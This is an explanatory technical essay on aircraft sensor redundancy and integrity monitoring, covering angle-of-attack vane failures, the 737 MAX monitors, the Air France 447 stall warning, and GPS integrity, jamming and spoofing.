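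The aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute when the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the descent began. The commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. Meanwhile, the computers rejected air data unit 3, the only one with a correct angle of attack, because it disagreed with the other two.

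The crew could not find a procedure for the situation. They exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who could see all three angles in a report the aircraft had sent automatically. At the technicians' suggestion, the crew switched off unit 3, the correct one. This changed nothing, and they switched it back on. The technicians later wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59, 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2. With unit 3 already rejected, the computers went into alternate law and the protection stopped. The aircraft landed with all 109 people unhurt.

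The stall protection failed to activate on the Perpignan flight and activated wrongly on the Lufthansa flight. The fault was almost identical, but the aircraft flew differently afterwards. The Perpignan aircraft slowed down, so its true angle of attack rose past the limit while the reading stayed the same. The Lufthansa aircraft accelerated until the limit fell below the reading. In December 2014 Airbus told A320-family crews to respond to such a false activation by switching off two of the three air data units. This deliberately makes voting impossible, so the computers disable the protection.

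Regulators had known for more than 20 years that two vanes could be wrong together. DGAC's *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), the second revision of a French civil aviation authority directive in force since February 1990, warned that two A320 vanes might move to a high angle at once and cause a nose-down command. The shared cause was the equipment installed to test the sensors, so operators had to disconnect the two wires that carried the test command to sensors 2 and 3.

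### The arithmetic of common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is a single cause that disables several supposedly separate channels at once. Suppose instead that three sensors fail independently, each on one flight in 10,000. The chance that a particular pair fails on the same flight is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. There are three pairs, so two of the three sensors fail together on about 3 flights in 100 million.

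Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause would strike on 5 flights in a million (5% of 1 in 10,000), about 170 times the figure for independent failures. Over 10 million flights, an engineer who assumed independence would expect 0.3 flights with two or more failed sensors, while the true expectation would be about 50.

The usual ways of improving a redundant system barely touch the shared part:

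| Design | Majority fails, independent causes only | Majority fails, 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, each failing once in 10,000 flights | 3 in 100 million | 5 in 1 million |
| Three sensors, each ten times as reliable | 3 in 10 billion | 5 in 10 million |
| Five of the original sensors | 1 in 100 billion | 5 in 1 million |

Making each sensor ten times as reliable reduces coincidental double failures a hundredfold but shared failures only tenfold. Adding two more sensors of the same kind does not reduce shared failures.

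In this example, shared causes add more risk than coincidence does if they account for more than 0.03% of failures. Showing that their share is smaller would be hard. If engineers examine *n* failures and find no shared cause, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*. Lowering that bound to 0.03% would take 10,000 failures with no shared cause among them, or about 33 million flights at the assumed failure rate.

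When Airbus developed the A330 and A340, its engineers considered the possibility that two units could give similar wrong angles and outvote a correct one. According to the ATSB, they judged a simultaneous failure of two units or related components to be "extremely improbable", which in certification means less than once in a billion flight hours. That figure is reasonable if the failures are independent, but two pairs of sensors froze on the similar A320 family within six years, which suggests that the calculation should have accounted for shared causes.

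The simple model counts every shared failure, which overstates the danger, because a vote gives a confident wrong answer only when the faulty sensors agree. In the 2015 Perth incident, all three airspeeds were wrong, but the ATSB found that the aircraft's systems detected the errors. Vanes that freeze in steady cruise are far more dangerous, because the ice locks them all at nearly the same angle.

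### Making failures more independent

Engineers can reduce the share of failures that have a common cause by using different types of sensor. Water that locks the bearing of a vane may not affect an instrument that derives the angle from air pressure. But severe icing or an error in the software that combines their readings could still disable both. Different types of instrument also disagree more when working properly, so designers have to widen the tolerance, which lets more small faults go undetected. And instruments that look different may depend on the same measurement, as the airspeed and altitude instruments did on the Transavia 737.

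Placing sensors far apart helps keep a single bird strike or damaged cable from disabling them all. But they are still exposed to the same cold air, and water used to rinse the fuselage can reach all of them.

Having different technicians service the sensors, or one technician service them on different days, makes a single mistake less likely to affect two of them. This would have helped little at Perpignan, where the harm came from rinsing the aircraft, not from work on the sensors. The airline would have had to treat the rinse as maintenance on all three sensors and check each of them afterwards. Separate maintenance also doesn't protect against manufacturing defects. BEA considers it possible that the substance in the Transavia sensor got there during manufacture. The sensor on the other side was clean, but two contaminated sensors from one batch could have stuck in similar ways.

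None of these measures makes sensors fully independent, so the voting software must also detect when the majority is wrong. A US Department of Transportation rule requires new flight-computer software on the A318, A319, A320 and A321 so that they better detect blocked vanes, including several blocked at once. This is meant to prevent the kind of nose-down command that the Lufthansa crew had to fight. Such software needs evidence beyond agreement among the vanes, such as whether a vane's reading changes when the aircraft slows down.

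## Checking a reading against what physics predicts

Physics can supply that evidence, because many of the quantities an aircraft measures depend on one another. In level flight, for example, a vane that stays still while the airspeed falls is probably stuck. This kind of check, which engineers call analytical redundancy, uses other measurements to calculate what a sensor should read, then compares the result with the actual reading. The weight message on the Perpignan flight came from such a comparison, although it directed the crew to the aircraft's weight and not to the frozen vanes.

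The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual. It is rarely zero even when everything works, because both the sensor and the prediction have errors. A monitor therefore divides the residual by its normal scatter:

z = (y − ŷ) / √(σ_y² + σ_ŷ²)

Here y is the reading, ŷ is the prediction, and σ_y and σ_ŷ are their typical errors, which the formula assumes to be independent. The monitor signals when |z| exceeds a chosen threshold.

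### Airspeed from lift

Ice can block the probes that measure airspeed, but the wing still has to produce enough lift to carry the aircraft. The speed it needs for that is

V = √(2nW / (ρ₀ S a (α − α₀))),

where n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ₀ the density of air at sea level, S the wing area and α the angle of attack. The wing gives no lift at the angle α₀, and a is the increase in its lift coefficient per degree above that.

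For a 60-tonne aircraft in level flight with a wing of 122 square metres, an angle of attack of 3 degrees, α₀ = −2 degrees and a = 0.1, the formula gives 125.5 metres per second, or 244 knots. If the vane is typically wrong by 0.3 degrees and the weight by 2%, the prediction has a typical error of 7.7 knots. Including the probe's typical error of 2 knots brings the combined scatter to about 8 knots.

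Now a blocked probe reads 150 knots. The residual is −94 knots and z is about −12. With normally distributed errors and a threshold of 4, a healthy probe would fail only about one independent check in 16,000, so this deviation is almost certainly not due to chance.

However, the test is coarse. A threshold of 4 corresponds to 32 knots, and a probe that reads 20 knots too high would fail only about 7% of checks. The 737-800 also compares its left and right airspeeds, and it reacts to a difference of 5 knots. Repeating the lift calculation may not help much, because its errors can persist. If the crew enter a weight 10% too high before take-off, every prediction on that flight will be about 12 knots too high. Comparing sensors directly is better for finding small differences, but a physical prediction can expose a large error that all the sensors share.

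A large residual also leaves open which measurement is wrong. A vane stuck at 3 degrees while the aircraft really flies at 150 knots would give exactly the same result as the blocked probe. Comparisons that use different measurements can separate the two faults:

| Comparison | Blocked probe | Stuck vane |
|---|---|---|
| Measured airspeed with the speed needed for lift | Large residual | Large residual |
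| Measured airspeed with ground speed and expected wind | Large residual | Small residual |
| Vane angle with nose attitude minus climb angle | Small residual | Large residual |

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), on Air France 447, shows how large the wind residual can be. Its example is an A330 flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind. If ice reduces the measured Mach number to 0.3, the calculated true airspeed falls from 461 to 182 knots. Because the ground speed has not changed, the computers calculate a tailwind of 249 knots to account for the difference.

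The A330's flight control computers also have a much simpler physical check. They switch to alternate law if the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. A real drop that fast would be a deceleration of about 1.6 g, far more than an airliner's engines and brakes can produce in flight. The check applies to the result of the vote, so it can work when ice has blocked most of the probes and the majority is wrong.

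Some aircraft can also give the crew a replacement speed. Airbus offers a digital backup speed calculated from angle of attack, weight and load factor, the same quantities as in the example. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a system that switches to backup airspeed when all the probes are wrong. The system can also derive a speed from the engine, which is less sensitive to debris than a probe.

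### The 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed each had two angle-of-attack vanes, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down, used only one of them. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off while the right stayed near 15. A wing at 74.5 degrees would have stalled completely, yet the aircraft was climbing and gaining speed, so a physical check could have rejected that reading without a second vane.

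Boeing's first remedy was to compare the two angle-of-attack vanes. According to Boeing's *What does MCAS do?*, MCAS now acts only if both vanes agree, and only once. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also required a test of the angle-of-attack sensor system before the aircraft returned to service. But when two vanes disagree, comparing them does not show which one is faulty. A bad reading could still corrupt the displayed airspeed and altitude, or set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

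The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore made a third source of angle-of-attack data a condition of the aircraft's return, as Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* reports. Boeing responded with the enhanced angle-of-attack system, a set of five software monitors in existing hardware that check the aircraft's two vanes without adding a third. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of the monitors.

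- *At take-off*, the vanes should turn briefly to a high value as the nose comes up. The aircraft is still moving along the runway at that moment, so raising the nose increases the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
- *After take-off*, once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vanes should read near zero. The lift formula explains why the angle falls. With the same weight and flap setting, accelerating from 150 to 250 knots reduces the angle above α₀ to 36% of its earlier value.
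- *After a bird strike*, a vane can swing to a very high value and lose the electric current that heats it. A high reading alone might mean a real stall, but a stall does not cut off the heater.

The first two monitors test a vane only when physics narrows down the correct reading, so they don't need a continuous estimate of the angle. The Lion Air vane would probably have failed the second test, because a reading 21 degrees too high could not settle near zero.

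When a vane fails a test, the software blocks its data from other systems or substitutes a default value. The pilots' main displays show the message "AOA FAIL" and whether it applies to the left or right vane. The Transavia crews got separate messages about airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, all caused by a single bad sensor, and had to work out the cause themselves.

Canada's regulator required one more change, a switch that turns off the stick shaker, because the shaker's noise and vibration make the aircraft harder to fly. Boeing describes the switch as a backup in case a bad reading gets past the monitors. The crew has to judge correctly that the warning is false. If they are wrong, or if the aircraft approaches a real stall later, they will have turned off the warning they need.

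Boeing's engineers also tested the monitors on old data by searching several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous generation of 737 for every angle-of-attack sensor failure. They concluded that at least one monitor would have caught each failure. This was the manufacturer's own test, and Boeing's account omits the number of failures and how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. Boeing's pilots also simulated failures in test flights, and the company says the monitors caught those too.

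The FAA certified the 737-7, the smallest MAX, on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the agency certified the 737-10, the largest, on 20 October. The 737-10 has the enhanced angle-of-attack system. Boeing expected to deliver the first 737-10 in the following months.

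FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains a law under which the approval of the 737-10 set two deadlines for the whole MAX family. From October 2027, FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX unless its design includes both the enhanced system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. From October 2029, operators may not fly any MAX without both. FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* states that the type certificate holder, Boeing, bears the cost.

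### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

A monitor that rejects bad data can also disable a warning that depends on those data. An angle-of-attack vane aligns with moving air, so on a parked aircraft it may point anywhere. The A330's computers therefore treated all three angle-of-attack values as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. According to BEA, the rule was meant to prevent false warnings, but without a valid angle, the stall warning could not sound.

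On Air France 447, low airspeed readings interfered with the stall warning in two ways. The first began seconds after ice crystals blocked the probes. The A330's stall warning sounds at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach numbers, and in cruise at Mach 0.8 the aircraft flies only about 1.5 degrees below that angle. The falsely low Mach readings probably raised the warning threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the angles the vanes were measuring. As a result, the crew heard the warning for only 0.9 and 0.4 seconds, when BEA calculated that it should have sounded for about 5 seconds and then for 2. BEA thinks these fragments may have led the crew to doubt the warning later.

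The aircraft kept climbing and losing speed. The warning returned 41 seconds after the first fragment, and this time it sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it.

The stall warning stopped at about the time the captain returned from his rest. The displayed speeds had recovered from the icing by then, but the angle of attack was approaching 40 degrees. At that angle, the speed probes no longer face the oncoming air and read far too low. The measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the computers rejected the angle-of-attack values even though the aircraft was deeply stalled.

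From then on, the warning gave misleading feedback. When the pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased and the measured speed rose, so at least one angle-of-attack reading became valid again and the stall warning resumed. At least twice, he then raised the nose, the speed readings fell, and the warning stopped. The warning came on ten times in this phase. Every valid angle-of-attack reading for the rest of the flight was 35 degrees or more.

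The 60-knot rule did not cause the stall, and the crew had already failed to respond to almost a minute of uninterrupted warning. BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover the aircraft when the captain returned. But it found that the warning's repeated starts and stops made it harder for him to understand what was happening. It recommended that EASA require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

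The crew also lacked a useful explanation of the original fault. The flight control computers had detected the sudden drop in airspeed, using a check designed to reveal several blocked probes. The messages listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, without identifying the airspeed readings as the cause. BEA recommended that EASA consider a dedicated warning for when this check is triggered.

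### When the model does not hold

The 60-knot rule assumed that a low measured airspeed meant there was too little airflow to align the vane. That assumption is sound for an aircraft on the ground, but it failed on flight 447 because the measured speed was no longer a good guide to the airflow. The last recorded rate of descent was 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots vertically, which is fast enough to move plenty of air past the vanes.

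Analytical redundancy works only if the model behind the prediction still holds during the failure it is supposed to detect. The lift formula, for example, holds only below the stall, where lift keeps increasing with the angle of attack. For the 60-tonne aircraft at 40 degrees, it would predict a speed of 84 knots. A stalled wing produces much less lift than the formula predicts, so the aircraft would be flying faster than that, and a monitor using the formula might reject a correct airspeed.

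The prediction can also depend on a faulty sensor. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* required new emergency procedures for the A320 family because ice on two vanes at once could make the backup speed scale inaccurate. In the worked example, with a vane frozen at 3 degrees, the backup scale would show 244 knots in level flight, however slowly the aircraft was flying.

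A vane that works normally at take-off and freezes later in the climb, as two did on the Lufthansa A321, would pass both of Boeing's take-off tests and show no sign of a bird strike. One of the two monitors Boeing has not described would have to catch it in flight.

Designers can reduce the danger by basing each validity rule on more than one kind of evidence. For example, the 60-knot rule could apply only when landing gear switches show that the aircraft is on the ground. In flight, the computers could keep the warning active at low measured speeds or display a message that stall warning is unavailable. The message would at least prevent the crew from mistaking a disabled warning for a recovery from the stall.

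## Bounding the error in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation receivers already signal when they reach their limits. During an approach, the receiver repeatedly calculates how large its position error could be and withdraws guidance if the result is too large for the operation. Aviation authorities have set numerical requirements for this self-assessment, including how often it may fail.

A receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. It has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Nobody aboard can measure the position error in flight, because that would require a more accurate position than the receiver provides, so the monitor has to use a bound on the error.

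### The requirements

Six terms describe what the bound must achieve.

- *Alert limit*: the largest position error an operation can tolerate.
- *Time to alert*: the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the alert reaching the operator.
- *Integrity risk*: the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely alert.
- *Protection level*: a bound, calculated by the receiver, that the true error exceeds only with a stated, very small probability.
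- *Continuity*: the probability that a service that works at the start of an operation keeps working until the end.
- *Availability*: the share of time in which the service meets its requirements, so that a crew can begin the operation.

The receiver does not know its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. Suppose the alert limit is 35 metres and the protection level is 20 metres. A true error of 25 metres is misleading because it exceeds the protection level, but the operation can tolerate it. An error of 40 metres is hazardously misleading because it also exceeds the alert limit, and it counts as a miss in the sense used for other monitors. If the protection level were 45 metres, the receiver would withdraw guidance even if the true error were only 2 metres.

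The strictest figures in common use apply to an approach on which satellite guidance takes the aircraft down to 200 feet, where the pilots must see the runway or climb away. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on integrity monitoring, gives these requirements:

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | Below 2 in 10 million per approach |
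| Loss of continuity | Below 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Vertical accuracy | Error below 4 m for 95% of the time |

An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second down a 3-degree slope descends 22 metres in six seconds, more than a third of the last 200 feet. It descends further while the crew reacts.

The continuity requirement limits false alarms as well as real outages. It allows about one interruption per 12,500 approaches, each lasting 150 seconds. That is 400 times the permitted rate of dangerous errors without an alert. The higher rate is reasonable because a crew that loses guidance can usually climb away and try again.

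Other operations have looser limits, as FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) shows:

| Operation | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit |
|---|---|---|
| En route, outside the contiguous US | 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) | None |
| Approach with lateral guidance only | 556 m | None |
| Approach with vertical guidance | 40 m | 50 m |
| Approach to 200 feet | 40 m | 35 m |

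En route, the horizontal limit is about 93 times as large as on the approach to 200 feet, and crews hold their altitude with barometric altimeters. According to *Advanced RAIM*, exceeding the error bound counts as a "major" failure en route but a "hazardous" one on a precision approach.

A receiver can meet its requirement and still leave the aircraft unprotected if the designers of the flight procedure assumed a stricter one. EASA's *Inadequate Protection of SBAS-Based Instrument Approach Procedures* (2026) describes such a case. For the climb after an abandoned approach, designers had protected a corridor extending 0.95 nautical miles either side of the path, assuming that aircraft would navigate to a standard of 0.3 nautical miles. Some receivers only have to meet a standard of 1 nautical mile. EASA's suggested remedies include raising the minimum height of the affected approaches.

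### Monitoring in the receiver

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses spare satellites to check whether the measurements agree. *Advanced RAIM* introduces the idea with two measurements of the same unknown position, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The readings are 0 and 10, so the best estimate is their average, 5.

The test statistic is again the difference divided by its normal scatter:

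t = (10 − 0) / √2 ≈ 7.

If both measurements were sound, a value this far from zero would occur about once in 650 billion trials. At least one measurement is therefore almost certainly faulty, but as with two vanes, the test cannot show which.

With satellites, the receiver compares whole position solutions.

1. It calculates a position from all the satellites in view.
2. It leaves out one satellite and calculates the position again, then repeats this for each of the others.
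3. It measures how far each of these positions lies from the full solution.
4. If any distance exceeds its threshold, the receiver signals a fault or tries to exclude the faulty satellite.
5. If all the distances are small enough, it calculates the protection level and compares that with the alert limit.

A receiver needs four satellites to compute a position, five to detect a fault, and six to exclude the faulty satellite. With only five, excluding any one leaves four measurements, which always fit some position exactly. The receiver then has five candidate positions and no evidence for choosing among them. With six, each set of five still has a spare measurement, so the receiver can check which set is consistent. Using a second constellation, such as Europe's Galileo alongside the American GPS, adds another clock difference to solve for and raises each of these minimums by one.

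A simplified example shows how the thresholds and the protection level work. Suppose a receiver has five direct measurements of its height, each with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The true height is 100 metres, and the readings are 101, 98, 103, 99 and 129 metres. A fault has added 30 metres to the last reading. The average of all five is 106 metres.

| Reading left out | Average of the other four | Distance from 106 |
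|---|---|---|
| 101 | 107.25 | 1.25 |
| 98 | 108.00 | 2.00 |
| 103 | 106.75 | 0.75 |
| 99 | 107.75 | 1.75 |
| 129 | 100.25 | 5.75 |

The threshold comes from the permitted rate of false alarms. When no reading is faulty, each distance has a standard deviation of 4/√20, or 0.89 metres. If the permitted rate is 4 in a million across all five comparisons, the threshold is 4.94 standard deviations, or 4.4 metres. Only the last distance exceeds it, so the receiver excludes the corresponding reading and uses 100.25 metres.

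If the last reading had been 99, every comparison would have passed. A smaller fault could still be present, but the test limits the error it could cause. If one reading is faulty, the fault doesn't affect the average of the other four, which lies within 4.4 metres of the full average. The full average can then be wrong by more than 10 metres only if the average of the other four is wrong by more than 5.6 metres.

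The protection level *V* adds up the ways in which the error could exceed the bound:

2Q(*V*/σ₀) + Σ *p*ₖ Q((*V* − *T*ₖ)/σₖ) = 2 × 10⁻⁷

Q(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds *z* standard deviations in one direction. The first term covers errors when nothing is faulty, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full solution. The sum covers the possible faults. For each fault *k*, *p*ₖ is its probability, *T*ₖ is the threshold, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the solution that leaves out the suspect measurement.

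In the example, σ₀ is 1.79 metres and σₖ is 2. If each reading has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, the equation gives a protection level of about 9.9 metres, well below the alert limit of 35 metres. Ordinary errors account for less than a fifth of the risk at that level, and faults too small to detect account for the rest.

After the receiver excludes a faulty reading, only four remain, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 11.6 metres. A real receiver would need a somewhat larger bound, because the permitted risk has to be divided among all the possible exclusions.

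The bound also depends on where the satellites are. If they are bunched in one part of the sky, leaving one out can make the position much less certain, so σₖ and the protection level rise.

The RAIM algorithms now used in aviation provide only horizontal guidance and assume that no more than one satellite is faulty at a time. Advanced RAIM would also support vertical guidance. It considers combinations of faults, including the failure of a whole constellation, but it needs reliable estimates of how often each fault occurs.

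### Monitoring from the ground

Satellite approaches to 200 feet currently rely on monitors on the ground. The American system is the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), and the European one is EGNOS. CFI Notebook's *Wide Area Augmentation System* lists 38 reference stations for WAAS. Each station compares its measured distance to a satellite with the distance expected from the station's surveyed position. Master stations turn the differences into corrections and error bounds, which geostationary satellites broadcast to aircraft. The aircraft's receiver uses this data to calculate its protection level.

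A ground station can detect an error that all the satellites share, because the station's position is known. A receiver in flight that uses receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) can only compare satellites with one another. But ground monitoring needs a large network and a working broadcast, while RAIM works wherever enough satellites are in view.

Between October and December 2025, the 95th percentile of vertical error ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 metres across the FAA's test sites in the contiguous United States. The 99th percentile of the vertical protection level ranged from 20 to 31 metres. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a bound of about 4.5 metres would be enough even at the worst site. The extra margin allows for rare conditions, such as a disturbance in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere that delays the signals.

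This caution reduces availability. Disturbances during a geomagnetic storm on 12 October 2025 led WAAS to raise its error bounds, and service for approaches to 200 feet was significantly degraded over Canada for more than ten hours. Positions may have remained accurate for much of that time, but the system could no longer guarantee their accuracy. Over the whole quarter, the service was available at least 99.46% of the time at every test site in the contiguous United States and 98.93% in Alaska.

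ESSP's *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026) records no integrity events, meaning that the error never exceeded the protection level at the monitoring stations in the service area. For approaches without vertical guidance, the largest error was 89% of the protection level, at Djerba in Tunisia. One year without such an event cannot prove that the risk is as low as 2 in 10 million.

Integrity and availability can differ widely, as they did in the same year. On 13 October EGNOS lost its signal completely. A receiver can easily detect such a loss, but the aviation service did not fully recover until 17 October. A target of 99% availability allows about 3.7 days of outage in a year, so this failure alone made every location miss the target. Without those days, more than 99% of the area promised the 200-foot service would have met it.

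### Faults that agree with one another

The leave-one-out test detects disagreement between solutions, so it misses errors that shift every solution to the same wrong place. In the height example, adding 30 metres to five sound readings gives 131, 128, 133, 129 and 129. Their average is 130, and leaving out any one reading changes it by less than a metre. The protection level is still 9.9 metres, although the true error is 30 metres.

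The same thing can happen in three dimensions. The standard model of the measurements is

y = G*x* + *n*,

where *x* is the position and clock error, G describes the directions to the satellites, and *n* is noise. If the measurements also contain an error G*d*, they become G(*x* + *d*) + *n*. These are exactly the measurements the receiver would get at the false position *x* + *d*, so no comparison among them can reveal the shift.

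Satellite operators can accidentally cause faults in several satellites at once. *Advanced RAIM* reports two faults that each affected several satellites in the Russian GLONASS constellation. In one, the operators adjusted the clock reference in stages, which left some satellites on a different reference from the rest. Advanced RAIM can guard against this by also calculating a position without the suspect constellation. It treats simultaneous faults across several constellations as too unlikely to matter.

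A spoofer can deliberately break that assumption by transmitting counterfeit satellite signals with the timing a receiver would observe at a false location. If the receiver follows only these signals, they agree with one another, and it can report a small protection level around the wrong position. The ground stations' checks don't help, because they monitor the real satellites and not the signals reaching the aircraft. But the false signals often don't replace all the real ones. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a Boeing engineer's presentation on interference, describes a mixture of real and false signals, which a consistency test has some chance of detecting.

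Jamming blocks the real signals instead. According to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), crews usually notice jamming at once, while spoofing can be harder to detect and is therefore riskier. Jamming can still be dangerous, though. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico during military GPS jamming, killing four people. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) cites a preliminary finding that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation.

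### How many flights encounter interference

Murphy's figures come from event monitors on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s, most of them recording between June 2024 and May 2025. Of 305,510 flights, 90,532 (about 30%) had symptoms of GPS interference. Loss of GPS accounted for 72% of the affected flights, position errors for 19%, and date or time errors for 9%. Position errors therefore affected about one in 18 of all flights, though spoofing may not have caused all of them.

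These are long-haul aircraft that often cross affected regions, so the rate for all airliners is probably lower. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, covers a broader group. It gives a provisional rate of 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021.

Counts of spoofing alone are less certain. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that EASA recorded about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that the real number is 50 times higher, which would be about 800 a day. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) estimated 1,500 spoofed flights a day in 2024, up from 300 earlier that year. The two estimates may cover different areas and events, so the lower figure for 2025 does not establish that spoofing has declined.

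Jamming and spoofing remain widespread. On 25 November 2026, EASA (2026) listed 43 regions of airspace as the main ones affected during the previous week, including Ankara, Warsaw, Lahore and Bangkok. To find jamming, EASA uses the integrity category that each aircraft broadcasts, which is based on the aircraft's own estimate of its position uncertainty and runs from 0 (very uncertain) to 11 (very precise). To find spoofing, EASA also looks for successive positions that would require a physically impossible speed.

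### False terrain alerts

A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground. Its look-ahead function can warn of a mountain before the aircraft is close enough for a downward-pointing radio altimeter to detect it. The FAA's *GPS Interference* lists this function among those that depend on satellite navigation. A false position or altitude can trigger a "PULL UP" warning when there is no high ground ahead. IATA also lists the opposite failure, in which the system doesn't give a needed warning.

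EASA reports false terrain alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain alerts also take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew climbing in response to a false terrain alert may get less warning of an aircraft above.

The danger can continue after the false signals stop. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup warns that the receiver may look normal to the crew while still holding false data. The Irish Times' *‘You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems.’* (2025) describes false alerts that appear hours later. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

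On the Boeing aircraft, 92% of affected flights recovered before landing, but about 7,000 did not. The recovery rate was 88% for position errors and 77% for date or time errors. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* therefore treats a change in the GPS date as a strong sign that the receiver may have trouble recovering.

Crews cannot always remove the false data themselves. The guidance explains that deselecting GPS in the flight management system protects the position used by that system but not the one used by the terrain warning system. Where the airline's procedures allow it, the crew can switch off the look-ahead function at cruise altitude. This prevents false alerts while terrain poses little danger, but the crew needs the function again during descent, when the receiver may still hold false data. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told KEYT that he feared repeated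 false alerts would make pilots lose trust in critical safety systems.

### Remedies in 2026

Murphy's presentation from August 2026 gives the state of several technical remedies:

| Remedy | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New receiver and terrain-warning software | More resistance to interference in existing equipment | Boeing has updates in progress |
| Receivers that use two frequencies and several constellations | More measurements to compare, including horizontal advanced RAIM | First certifiable standard expected in early 2027 |
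| Signal authentication | Evidence that a navigation message came from a real satellite | Galileo's version is part of the work on new receiver standards |
| Antennas with adjustable reception | Less sensitivity in the direction of an interfering transmitter | Joint work on standards is just beginning |
| Better use of ground radio beacons | A position that does not depend on satellites | Standards in development |

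Each remedy has a weakness. A spoofer who imitates several constellations can make the additional measurements agree too. Authenticating a message does not prove that it arrived at the right time, so a transmitter that records and rebroadcasts genuine signals may still cause a false position. Adjustable antennas exploit the fact that satellite signals arrive from many directions while a spoofer's usually come from one. But according to Murphy, protecting integrity while such an antenna is active is a major open problem.

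The aircraft can also compare its satellite position with the position from an inertial system, which tracks movement from measured acceleration and rotation. Inertial errors grow with time, so designers often use GPS to correct them, but a spoofed GPS position can then corrupt the inertial position and make the comparison unreliable. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* therefore advises crews to deselect the mode that combines the two, where applicable.

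Cockpit alerts are also in development. EASA's July 2026 bulletin states that no specific alert shows crews whether they are experiencing jamming or spoofing. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency's JASPER is intended to detect suspicious signals and display a warning. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an event monitor that runs in the aircraft's maintenance function and logs symptoms and locations for Boeing to analyse.

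Controllers can provide a separate check that does not use satellite data. IATA recommends a ground-based warning that compares an aircraft's reported pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude. Monitoring of the interference itself is less complete. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that FAA had no defined capability to detect all such radio threats in real time.

EASA advises crews to check their position against ground beacons and GPS time against another clock. Some aircraft systems already make similar comparisons, but Murphy notes that engineers designed them for signal failures and that their effectiveness against spoofing is "unquantified". No one has therefore demonstrated a limit comparable to 2 in 10 million for an aircraft receiving counterfeit signals.

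## Testing equipment from within, and the cost of false alarms

A satellite receiver checks the signals that reach it, and most electronic units on an aircraft also check themselves, using circuits and software known as built-in test. These tests look for faults in a unit's memory, processor and connections, and the results help a mechanic decide what to replace.

Some tests run when the unit switches on. For example, the manufacturer can add up all the numbers in the program memory and store the total, called a checksum. At each power-up, the processor adds the numbers again and compares the result with the stored total. If three memory cells should hold 12, 7 and 30, the total is 49, and a fault that changes the 7 to a 9 gives 51. But a second fault that changes the 12 to a 10 would bring the total back to 49. Engineers therefore often use a more complex calculation, the cyclic redundancy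 check. A 32-bit version misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases.

Other tests run continuously. A watchdog timer counts down from, say, 100 milliseconds, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the processor or reports a fault. The timer cannot detect a program that runs on schedule but calculates wrong values.

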